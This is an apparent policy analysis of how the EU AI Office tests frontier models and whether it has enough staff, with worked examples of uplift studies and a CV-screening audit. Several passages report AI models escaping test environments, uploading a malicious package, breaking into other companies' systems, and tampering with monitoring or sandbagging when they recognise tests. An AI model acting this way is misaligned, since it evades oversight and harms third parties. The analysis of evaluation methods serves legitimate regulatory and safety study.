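Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to test models. The Next Web presents ENISA's access to Mythos as an early example of the Act at work and credits Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties. ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, such as finding flaws in European software before attackers do. This work is useful, but it won't show whether Anthropic assessed the model's risks properly. ENISA also doesn't have access to the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

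A formal decision under Article 92 would have set Anthropic a deadline and carried the threat of a fine, but it would not have given the EU a secure place to run the model. Anthropic could also hardly have obeyed it while a US directive required the opposite. The Commission and ENISA plan to set up a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre by the end of 2026. They have good reason to be careful, because a regulator's testers could also configure an evaluation badly. In September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library.

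### One evaluation from start to finish

There is no public Article 92 case to follow, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the office wants to know whether a model would help someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience make a dangerous pathogen.

Experts first turn this worry into a risk scenario. They divide the attempt into four stages and estimate that, without AI, the person has a 50% chance of completing each of three stages and a 10% chance of completing the hardest. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.25%. A model that raises the chance of completing the hardest stage from 10% to 30% triples the overall chance, to 3.75%. Raising the chance for an easier stage from 50% to 70% increases the overall chance to only 1.75%. The office should therefore spend its money on testing the hardest stage.

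The office then sets a threshold for concern. Suppose it decides that no model should double the overall chance. For the hardest stage, the threshold is then an increase from 10% to 20%, or ten percentage points. Science alone cannot determine the threshold, because it depends on how much extra risk the public should accept. The office should choose it before seeing any results, or the provider will say that the office changed it afterwards.

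The test is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they choose a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills. They recruit 120 biology graduates and randomly assign half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more talented than the other.

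The result can depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. Volunteers who have never used the model for laboratory work may fail because they ask it poor questions, so the testers train them first. The testers also use a version that doesn't refuse requests, since determined attackers often find a way around refusals. Testing the version on sale separately would show how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

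The testers write down what counts as success before the study begins. The graders aren't told which volunteers had the model, because a grader who expects the model to help might otherwise score the people who used it more generously.

Suppose 6 of the 60 volunteers without the model succeed, and 18 of the 60 with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, twice the threshold. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. The office can say with some confidence that the model helps, but not that it helps by more than ten points. If it repeated the study with 240 people in each group and found the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 13 to 27 points, entirely above the threshold.

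The study the office needs depends on what it wants to do. The smaller study might justify an order to reduce the risk, which requires a serious and substantiated concern under the Act. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider broke a duty, for example by telling the office that the model gave no meaningful help when a competent test would have shown that it did.

The provider can take either decision to court. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The case team would therefore want a dated test plan, a digital fingerprint of the exact model it tested, the results of every volunteer, including those who dropped out, and a reanalysis by people who did not run the study. It should also word the finding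 narrowly, because "this version raised biology graduates' success at this task by 13 to 27 points" is much easier to defend than "this model is dangerous".

One drawback of a narrow finding is that providers can say they have shut down the model and are using a different one, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. A study with 480 volunteers could take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The office would also need a quick automated test to check whether the new model has the same ability.

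### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare models, and a comparison can remain valid despite errors that would invalidate a legal finding. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so every model loses those points. The ranking hardly changes, but a model that scores 52% overall has scored about 58% on the valid questions. If a model must score below 55% to pass, the regulator will clear one that should have failed.

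Benchmarks also tend to measure isolated skills. A high score on virology questions is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. Benchmark developers also don't have to give the company a chance to reply.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability. Suppose a model tampers with its monitoring software in 8% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises three-quarters of the office's tests, the office will measure a rate of 2%, a quarter of the rate customers will experience. Running more tests of the same kind would make the office more confident in the 2% figure without correcting it.

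Testers can leave out the attempts in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without mentioning it. A better approach is to build tasks from records of real work, with the untidy files and irrelevant messages that invented tasks usually lack. Fine-tuning the model on a few correct solutions may bring out an ability it has hidden. Testers can also look for activity inside the model that accompanies its recognition of tests, suppress that activity and see whether the behaviour changes, but the suppression may change the behaviour even if recognising the test had no effect on it.

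Most of these methods need the weights or close cooperation from the provider. This is the best reason for the Commission to ask for more than an API, even though customers only use the API. The Scientific Panel discussed loss-of-control incidents and how far people can still monitor new models at a special meeting on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission.

### The 9 million euro contract

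The office began buying help with evaluations more than a year before it could demand access to a model. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported an upcoming tender worth 9,080,000 euros, split into six lots. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced in February 2026 that it would lead the first lot, and Technopolis Group has announced that it is working on sociotechnical risks. The leaders of the other four lots are not clear from public announcements.

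| Lot | Subject | Lead contractor | Others named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Not clear | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | Not clear | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Not clear | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, which come from how people and institutions use AI | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark; academics from Leiden and Oxford |
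| 6 | Software and computing for testing AI agents | Not clear | None |

The five lots on particular risks cover much the same work. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks contractors to run workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, build new tests, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They must also brief the office on new developments and carry out complex evaluations, such as uplift studies, on demand. Lot 6 provides the system on which the office can test agents.

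A consortium led by FAR.AI will test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks over three years. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), it will produce threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies and assessments of frontier models. The division of labour is sensible. SecureBio specialises in biological threats, SaferAI specialises in risk modelling, and Equistamp supplies the engineers who turn experts' questions into tests that run reliably many times.

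The budget is small for the work. An average lot gets about 1.5 million euros over three years, or 500,000 euros a year. If each volunteer in the larger uplift study cost 1,000 euros in pay and laboratory time, that study would use nearly a year's budget. Contractors will probably have to rely on automated tests and keep human studies for the few cases where a decision depends on them.

### Tests that only the Commission has

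The tender requires new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". The notice gives no reason, but several are plausible. Published questions can leak into training data, and a company that knows them can train its model to pass. For CBRN risks, a good set of questions and answers might help an attacker.

If a model scores 80% on a public test and 55% on a private one of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones. The office can make this comparison only while its own questions stay secret, but every test through a provider's API puts them on the provider's computers. Switching off the logs reduces the risk of a leak, and running the model on the Commission's own machines would reduce it further.

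Outside researchers can't find the mistakes in a secret test. The Commission will also have trouble keeping a test secret after basing a finding on it, because the provider has a right to see the evidence against it. As a compromise, the Commission could show the test only to the outside experts whom the provider may hire to read the case file. The office could also publish its methods and a few sample questions, and retire a test after using it in a case.

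### The Scientific Panel

The Commission can also get expertise from the Scientific Panel, which it appointed on 1 June 2026. Applications had closed in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission had to appoint at least one person from each EU and EEA country with a qualified candidate, and no more than three from any country. If two candidates were equally qualified, it had to prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

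Up to a fifth of the members may come from outside the EU and EEA. The European Commission lists 11 such members, one below the maximum. The Panel therefore gives the office access to people it could not hire as contract agents, such as the Canadian Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and another member, Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code's safety chapter, so they know what its vaguer phrases were intended to mean. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

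The Panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. Members may prepare one on their own initiative, but under the European Commission's 2025 rules they are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert who notices something alarming in a new model therefore has to investigate it unpaid, alongside a full-time job, and then persuade 30 colleagues to support an alert.

Confidentiality makes this harder. If the Panel asks the office to obtain documents from a company, only the member leading the task and two contributors may read them. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert based on those documents would come from members who had not seen them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it also means the Panel will most easily issue alerts about dangers that are already public.

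National authorities can ask for the Panel's help too, and the office decides whether the members have time. The Panel is well suited to reviewing a test plan or arguing about a threshold, but it can't replace people who work with the models every day.

### In-house or outside testers

Contracting out model testing is attractive to a regulator that hires slowly. Specialist firms seem to have skills the regulator lacks and to be able to start sooner, and the regulator pays them only when it needs them. Whether it should rely on them depends on how real these advantages are, and on whether the firms can keep secrets, stay independent and do work the regulator can judge.

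The Commission can bring in outside experts faster than it can hire staff, though the advantage was smaller for the first contract. About eight months passed between the news of the tender and the start of Technopolis Group's work in January 2026. Later appointments can be much faster because the Commission may keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without another selection procedure. The people it hires through its July 2026 call will start in 2027. In an emergency, however, the fastest option is a specialist who already works for the office and tested the previous version of the same model.

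The argument from scarce skills is weaker, because contractors recruit from the same small group of people. Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators even thinner than the office's own safety staff. SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If both governments rely on the same firm and it overlooks something, neither may notice. The UK institute, however, received 18 bids for a contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The institute has about 90 technical staff and still buys outside help, which suggests that in-house skill doesn't remove the need for contractors. For rare expertise, such as nuclear materials, contracting also makes more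 sense than employing someone full-time for a few weeks' work a year.

A company's secrets are harder to protect when people outside the Commission test its models. Experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must maintain proper security, and it can dismiss them if they don't. But lot 1 alone involves six organisations, each with its own staff and computers. The Commission can let these organisations write the tests and then run the tests itself, so that they never receive a company's model weights.

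Independence is the most serious difficulty. A firm may red-team models for an AI company and, a few months later, test that company's model for the Commission while hoping for more business from both. It could stop looking for problems a little early without falsifying anything, and nobody would know what further testing would have found. The Commission must consider such recent contracts before it appoints an evaluator, but they do not automatically exclude the firm. The rule also covers only experts who carry out an evaluation under Article 92, although a firm can influence the result just as much by designing the test.

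A blanket ban on such firms would be a mistake, because they often gained their skills by testing companies' models. The Commission could instead publish contractors' ties, keep them off work involving recent clients, and have two teams test the same model without seeing each other's results. It should also watch for links within its own system. For example, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, sits on the Scientific Panel and should not review FAR.AI's tests for the office.

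The office can, to some extent, judge work it could not do itself. It could give a contractor a model in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability and see whether the contractor finds it. A few specialists could organise this check without being experts in every risk. They could also rerun a random tenth of the attempts and compare the scores.

These checks catch careless testing more easily than poor test design. If a contractor tests the wrong stage of an attack, every rerun will confirm its results. Someone at the office has to understand the scenario well enough to object before testing starts, and that person needs experience running evaluations to know where they usually fail. The office should therefore use contractors to build tests and supply rare expertise. Its own staff should choose the thresholds, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities,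 and repeat any test that the Commission plans to base an order or a fine on.

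## Whether the EU AI Office has enough technical capacity

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, and about half of them worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. This is probably enough to supervise a handful of leading companies closely, as long as few of them need a full investigation at once. It is too few for all the office's work since 2 August, when it also became responsible for many AI systems. The Commission estimated that the added work needs 38 more people, and those posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

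### What could be in short supply

A regulator can have plenty of staff and still lack the skills, tools, access to models or legal powers to do its job. Hiring more people would fix only some of these problems.

The office seems strongest in cybersecurity. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the AI Safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such a unit could question OpenAI closely about an agent that broke out of its test environment, yet have nobody able to judge a laboratory study in virology. The reported answer gives no breakdown for other fields, so the size of any such gap is unknown.

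The Commission last described its AI Act tools in detail in the financial statement attached to its omnibus proposal of November 2025, which is available from the Council of the EU. It wrote that most of the IT tools, including systems for handling cases and registering AI systems, were still in development or about to launch. Hiring more evaluators won't help if the office has nowhere safe to run a dangerous model, and the secure platform for testing outside companies' models is not due until the end of 2026.

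The Commission's power to demand access to models is still untested, so nobody knows how quickly a reluctant company would comply.

The legal powers are strong compared with those in other EU laws, though Christoph notes that the maximum fine is lower, at 3% of turnover compared with 6% under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and 4% under the EU's data protection law. But the Commission fines GPAI providers directly, whereas 27 national authorities enforce data protection, some of them slowly. The main legal weakness is the dispute over whether the AI Act covers tests before a model's release, which a court can settle but hiring more engineers can't.

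### How many people work there

Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, reported in May 2024 that the office would have 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, counted only about 85. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), he wrote that only around 30 of them worked on implementing the Act.

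| Date | Whole office | Regulation and Compliance | AI Safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (plan) | 140 | Not given | Not given | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Not given | Not given | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Not given | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 34 | 38 | Tech Policy Press |

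The office therefore reached its planned size about two years after the Commission announced it, but it missed a later target. According to Transformer, in autumn 2025 it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Departures may explain part of the shortfall.

The AI Office's total of 145 staff overstates its enforcement capacity, because 73 of them work outside the two enforcement units, on matters such as robotics, health and innovation. The 72 in the enforcement units, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, include lawyers, policy officers and administrators. If "most" of AI Safety's 38 staff being technical means about 25 people, and Regulation and Compliance has a few technical experts too, the office has perhaps 30 technical staff working on enforcement. That is about a third as many as the UK's AI Security Institute had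 in August 2025.

Published counts of the AI Safety unit differ slightly. Stan gave 36 in late July 2026, and the June figure was over 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units together, which leaves 37 for AI Safety if the other unit had 34. A few arrivals and departures could explain all of these differences, and so could different ways of counting people on loan or on short contracts. The figure of 38 is the most useful because a Commission official gave it together with the totals for the other unit and the whole office. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI estimated that about 35 people work on enforcement, which probably describes one of the two units.

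### The 38 extra posts

The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office. Tech Policy Press reports that the posts are subject to the 2027 budget procedure, and Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027* explains that Parliament and the Council have until the end of 2026 to adopt the budget. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) was therefore premature in describing the EU as already expanding the office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies.

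In the omnibus financial statement, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents, a unit in which two people working half-time count as one. It planned to move 15 from other work and recruit 38. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) mistakenly reported all 53 as additional staff, although 15 were already there.

Those 15 consist of five officials, five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, three people to set up a testing scheme for companies, and two to manage IT tools. The Commission describes none of them as a specialist in testing models, so recruits will probably do most of the new technical work.

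The roughly 40 contract jobs that the Commission advertised in July 2026 are probably the same posts, or nearly so, because they match in number and depend on the same budget. Adding the two figures together would therefore probably count about 40 posts twice. If the Commission fills the jobs, the two units will grow from about 72 people to about 112.

The hiring plan is already late. The Commission budgeted 4.1 million euros for 2026, assuming that the additional staff would work for half of that year, and 7.7 million for 2027. It now expects to fill the advertised jobs in 2027.

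About three-quarters of the 2027 money is for staff. Only 0.5 million euros is for operations, and the statement includes no money for new IT. The funds come largely from the Digital Europe programme, which also pays for AI projects, among other things, so hiring supervisors leaves less money for developing AI. For comparison, the office started with a budget of 46.5 million euros.

The AI Office will also compete for money in the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*, from heise online, reports that the Commission wants 2,500 more digital staff across EU authorities and blames earlier cuts of 5% for part of the shortage.

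### What the July 2026 amendments added

The omnibus gave the office new work at short notice. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the office's new responsibilities applied from 2 August, less than seven weeks later (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). However, the office had known about the proposal since November.

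The office's new responsibility for systems that companies build on their own models also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The exceptions are substantial. National authorities remain responsible for systems used by, for example, border control authorities and financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

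For a system within its scope, the office may have to read the documentation, inspect training and test data, supervise real-world trials, deal with serious incidents and answer complaints. It can also carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. Some systems need an independent assessment before they go on sale, which the Commission's proposal also assigned to the office. Much of this work differs from testing a general-purpose model, so a specialist who can measure a model's hacking ability may know little about testing whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants fairly.

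The work arrives in stages, so the present shortage is smaller than 38. Duties to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot began in August 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, by which time the recruits should have arrived. The Commission planned for a start-up period in 2026 and 2027. Its estimate of 53 predates the final deal, so it may not exactly match the final list of exceptions.

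Some of the work overlaps with what the office already does. If the same team examines a company's model and its chatbot, it has to learn only once how the company tests and monitors its products. The Commission made this argument for centralising supervision, and it is a good one in the case of companies like OpenAI that sell both.

The overlap with platform supervision is less clear-cut. In January 2026 the Commission's DSA staff opened proceedings over manipulated sexual images linked to Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. The AI Act's ban on systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, so two teams in the same department could now examine the same feature under different laws. They could share what they learn about how it works, but each would still have to prove an infringement under its own law.

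### The case for more staff

People who say that the office is understaffed rarely set out the whole argument. It has four steps:

1. The office's tasks need many specialists.
2. Its present staff cannot cover them.
3. Contractors, the Scientific Panel and companies' own reports cannot fill the gap.
4. More posts would solve the problem.

Transformer supports the first step by pointing out that the office has well over 100 responsibilities. This is a weak measure of work, because publishing a template, which is finished after a few months, counts the same as supervising Google. The range of expertise needed is better evidence. The Commission listed ten kinds of technology specialist in its July call. The office needs at least two of each, because people fall ill and resign, so covering the full range takes at least 20 people. This minimum doesn't show how many companies those 20 people could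 supervise.

The Commission wrote in November 2025 that the AI Office's staffing levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". Both sides can cite this statement, because it means the office could not take on the omnibus tasks without help but implies that it had enough people for GPAI models. Officials wrote it to justify new funding, and they had little experience of what enforcement would take because they could not demand documents or fine anyone until nine months later.

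Most evidence of actual strain at the office is old. Voss complained in 2024 that companies had waited months for a template on training data, and that a consultation on banned practices had opened only three months before the bans were due to apply. The office has grown a great deal since then. In August 2026, within about three weeks of gaining its powers, it sent information requests to more than 30 companies. But reading the replies takes far longer than sending the requests, and the Commission has not published its progress.

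Outside help reduces the number of staff the office needs. The contractors and the panel provide some of it, and Pisonero Hernández reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the department. But the office still needs a core of experienced staff to direct contractors and check companies' reports.

### How many would be enough?

The two best-known staffing demands are far above the present total. Voss wanted over 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030, in a report that Christoph cites.

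Voss based the figure of 200 staff mainly on comparisons with other teams. The UK's institute then had over 150 staff and no law to enforce, and Virkkunen had promised 200 people for the DSA. These comparisons show that governments can afford teams of this size, but they don't show that the AI Office's tasks require one. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so that figure is hard to judge.

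Reaching 160 people by the end of 2030 would take more hires than the gap in staff numbers, because departing staff would also need replacing. With all 40 new jobs filled, the two units would have about 112 people at the end of 2027. But up to 27 technology specialists from the 2024 recruitment rounds will reach the six-year limit on their contracts in 2030. The Commission could therefore need about 75 more hires in three years, or 25 a year. It would need more if some of the 112 worked on other parts of the Act.

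A rough calculation of staff per company is more informative than either target. It rests on four assumptions:

- 25 of AI Safety's 38 staff are technical.
- They spend half their time on particular companies and the rest on methods, contracts, briefings and recruitment.
- A formal case occupies four specialists full-time.
- Half of the 40 new jobs go to technical staff in the unit, who divide their time in the same way.

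The first two assumptions give the equivalent of 12.5 full-time specialists for all the companies whose models pose systemic risk. The number of these companies is also uncertain, so the table covers 5 to 15, the range assumed when the Code's safety chapter was drafted, and a higher figure of 30.

| Companies with systemic-risk models | Specialists per company now | Specialists for each remaining company during two formal cases | Specialists per company with 20 more technical staff |
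|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If routine supervision of one company takes one full-time specialist, the office can supervise ten companies, but not while it investigates two of them. The Commission is reportedly preparing cases against both OpenAI and Anthropic. With 20 more specialists, the office could run both cases and still have about 1.8 people for each of the other eight companies.

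The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If specialists spent three-quarters of their time on companies, the present staff would provide 1.9 specialists for each of ten companies. If supervising a company took three people, the office would be short of staff even with only five companies and no formal cases. The number of companies matters most, since an increase from 10 to 30 would outweigh the benefit of all the new recruits. Raising the compute threshold so that fewer companies are covered could therefore help the unit as much as hiring would.

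The average of 1.3 people per company also hides the problem of skills, because each person understands only some of the risks. Each company gets a small part of the time of one biologist, one security researcher and several other specialists. If the only biologist leaves, the office cannot properly supervise biological risk at any company.

### The team that enforces the Digital Services Act

The DSA team is a good comparison for the AI Office because it belongs to the same department, uses similar powers and also depends heavily on contract agents. In 2025 it had about 138 full-time equivalents on the supervisory tasks that platforms pay for, 92 of them contract agents, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). More people than this did the work, since the report counts only the time they spent on those tasks.

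At the end of 2025 there were 24 designated platforms and search engines, so the DSA team had almost six full-time equivalents for each. If ten companies have systemic-risk models, the AI Office's two units have about seven people for each of them, but fewer than two and a half for each of the 30 or more companies that received information requests. So whether the AI Office is worse staffed than the DSA team depends on how much attention ordinary GPAI providers need.

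The difference in funding is clearer. The Commission spent 46.1 million euros on enforcing the DSA in 2025, about as much as the AI Office's entire starting budget. Almost half went on things other than staff, including 2.8 million for databases, digital tools and equipment such as forensic systems. The team also spent 9.6 million on outside expertise, more than the AI Office's testing contracts will cost over three years.

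The platforms pay for most of this. According to Euronews, the Commission charges an annual fee to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, capped at 0.05% of the company's worldwide profit in the previous year. It collected 54.8 million euros for 2026. The AI Act has no general fee of this kind, so the AI Office has to compete with other EU spending for its budget.

A similar fee on AI companies would be affordable. In 2025 a contract agent cost the Commission about 127,000 euros, including office space and IT. Raising the two units from 72 people to Pour Demain's figure of 160 would cost about 11 million euros a year, or 1.1 million each if ten companies split it equally. But a cap based on profit would exempt any company that was still losing money. Turnover would be a better basis, and the Act already uses it for fines.

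Fees also have drawbacks. Companies including Meta, TikTok, Google and Amazon had brought eleven court cases over the DSA fees that were still pending in March 2026. EU lawmakers would also have to amend the AI Act to introduce a fee, soon after amending it to simplify compliance.

The DSA team also provides the best evidence against the last step of the understaffing argument, that more posts would solve the problem. It had secure funding for 2025 and recruited 80 people that year, but they arrived later than planned. The European Commission spent 8.1 million euros less on staff than it had forecast, a shortfall of 28% of the staff budget. Including underspending on operations, the surplus was 15.7 million euros, more than the annual cost of the 88 extra people in Pour Demain's target. Given how slowly the AI Office has hired so far, it could also receive its 38 posts and leave some unfilled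 for much of 2027.

### Would a bigger office enforce more?

Some people accept that staff are scarce but say the office can manage if it chooses its work well. Touzet told Tech Policy Press that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested it could start with cyber risks, which would suit a unit whose technical strength is in cybersecurity, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control. SaferAI works on the office's CBRN contract, so it knows the subject and has some stake in how the office spends its money.

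Concentrating on the leading developers is sensible because a failure at one of them could do the most harm. But a team occupied with OpenAI and Google might miss a dangerous model below the compute threshold, so at least one or two people should keep watching the rest of the market, even during a large case.

The Code of Practice also saves the AI Office work, since signatories can expect fewer requests. Transformer counted 27 signatories in September 2025. Among the big companies, Meta refused to sign and X signed only the safety chapter. For a small signatory with an ordinary model, a short check each year may be enough.

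The Code saves the office much less work where the risks are greatest. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, but their models have since broken into other companies' systems, and the two companies now receive more questions than anyone else. Signing may reduce arguments about what a company should do, but it does not prove compliance. The office's staff also have to read the detailed reports that the Code requires.

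A lack of political will could hold back enforcement however many specialists the office has. After the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under another digital law in July 2026, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading AI companies are also American. Shortly before the AI Office's powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission's leaders to use them with "confidence and resolve", which suggests they were worried about political will as well as staffing.

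The Commission's record of enforcing the DSA fits this worry, but it may have other explanations. The Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. By then it had opened 19 formal proceedings. Its DSA team was larger and better funded than the AI Office's but still did not produce quick fines. Politics may have slowed it, and the Commission may also have wanted its first decision to survive in court.

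The first AI cases should make it easier to tell these limits apart. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and the cases stall because nobody can run or interpret the necessary tests, the office needs more specialists or better tools. If a court rules that the Act does not cover a model's escape during testing, lawmakers have to change the Act. And if a case team finishes its findings but the Commission delays adopting them, hiring another 40 people will not speed up the decision.

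## Technical staff in the national authorities of EU states

National authorities will supervise most AI systems in the EU, however large the AI Office becomes. These systems include software that helps employers choose staff and banks judge borrowers. Checking them requires people who can tell whether a product works properly for everyone it affects, but rarely someone who could train a frontier model. In June 2026, two-thirds of member states had not finished deciding which authorities would employ these people.

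### What national authorities check

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that test certain products before sale, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities can examine a provider's documents, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to them.

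National authorities already share enforcement of the Act's bans and transparency duties with the AI Office. Some of this work is simple, since any official can open a chatbot and see whether it tells users they are talking to a machine. Checking high-risk systems will take much more technical work. The Spanish government's *Presentación AESIA Coruña* (La Moncloa, 2024) lists recruitment, promotion, staff evaluation and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

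An inspector of a high-risk system assesses how well it does one job for the people it affects, whereas a specialist testing a GPAI model for systemic risk assesses what the most dangerous users could do with it. The inspector's work is closer to statistics and auditing than to AI research, because it involves finding out where the training data came from, how often the system is wrong about different groups, what its logs record and whether the person supervising it can overrule it in practice.

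Many of these systems will reach the market without an outside check. The Future of Life Institute explains that independent assessment before sale applies to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need one. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, assesses its own product, so an inspector may be the first outsider to test it.

### Inspecting a CV-screening system

In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warned a company about an AI tool it might introduce to screen CVs, according to the agency's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026). Data protection law already covers such tools, but the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to them until December 2027. The following inspection is fictional and set in 2028.

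A software company sells employers a system that scores CVs and recommends applicants for interview. An older applicant complains that the system rejected her within seconds for a job she had done for years. An inspector asks the software company for its documents and data, and the employer for its logs.

| Evidence | What the inspector looks for |
|---|---|
| Conformity documents | Whether the provider tested the version it sells, and which errors it found |
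| Training data | Whose CVs it contains, and who decided which applicants were good |
| Error rates | Separate results for men, women and different age groups |
| Logs | The score for each application, the version in use and any later changes |
| Human oversight | Who can overrule the system, and how often they do |

The logs cover 10,000 applications. The system recommended 30% of the 8,000 applicants under 50, but only 21% of the 2,000 aged 50 or over. The gap is a reason to look further, but it does not show that the system is unfair, because the older applicants may have lacked a required qualification more often.

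The inspector therefore compares suitable applicants. She draws 400 CVs at random from each age group, removes the dates and asks experienced recruiters to judge them. They consider 120 people in each group suitable. The system had rejected 24 of the suitable younger applicants (20%) and 42 of the suitable older ones (35%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 26 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reading 800 CVs at five minutes each takes about 67 hours, which is manageable even for a small authority.

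The provider's documents could easily have hidden this problem. The system rejects about 23% of suitable applicants overall, which is close to the rate for the younger group because most applicants are under 50. If the provider had reported only the overall rate, the figure would have been accurate, but the inspector would not have seen the difference between the age groups, which was the most important information.

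The inspector next copies 500 CVs and changes only the dates, so that each applicant seems 15 years older but has the same experience. The system gives the older version a lower score in 140 pairs, a higher score in 60 and the same score in 300. If apparent age made no difference, the older version should score lower about as often as it scores higher. A possible reason for the gap is that the provider trained the system on the past decisions of an employer that had mostly hired recent graduates.

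The provider replies that a recruiter makes every final decision. But according to the logs, recruiters opened only 90 of the 7,180 applications the system did not recommend, so they had little chance to correct its mistakes. Much of the fault is the employer's if it ignored instructions to review rejected applications, or the provider's if the software made those applications hard to find.

The Act sets no maximum difference between groups, so the authority has to argue that the data, testing or oversight was inadequate, and the provider can object that recruiters disagree about who is suitable. The test with changed dates helps answer that objection because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the applicants. The inspector has also not needed the source code, which the Act lets authorities see for high-risk systems only when documents and tests are not enough.

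### What Article 70 requires of states

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, states must give their authorities adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. Each authority must have enough staff "permanently available" who between them understand AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. One person can cover several of these fields, but the word "permanently" makes it hard to justify relying only on consultants hired for each case.

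States must review their needs every year. By 2 August 2025 they also had to report to the Commission on what money and staff their authorities have and whether these are adequate, and they must report again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them, so most public information about national staff comes from job notices, budgets and ministers' announcements.

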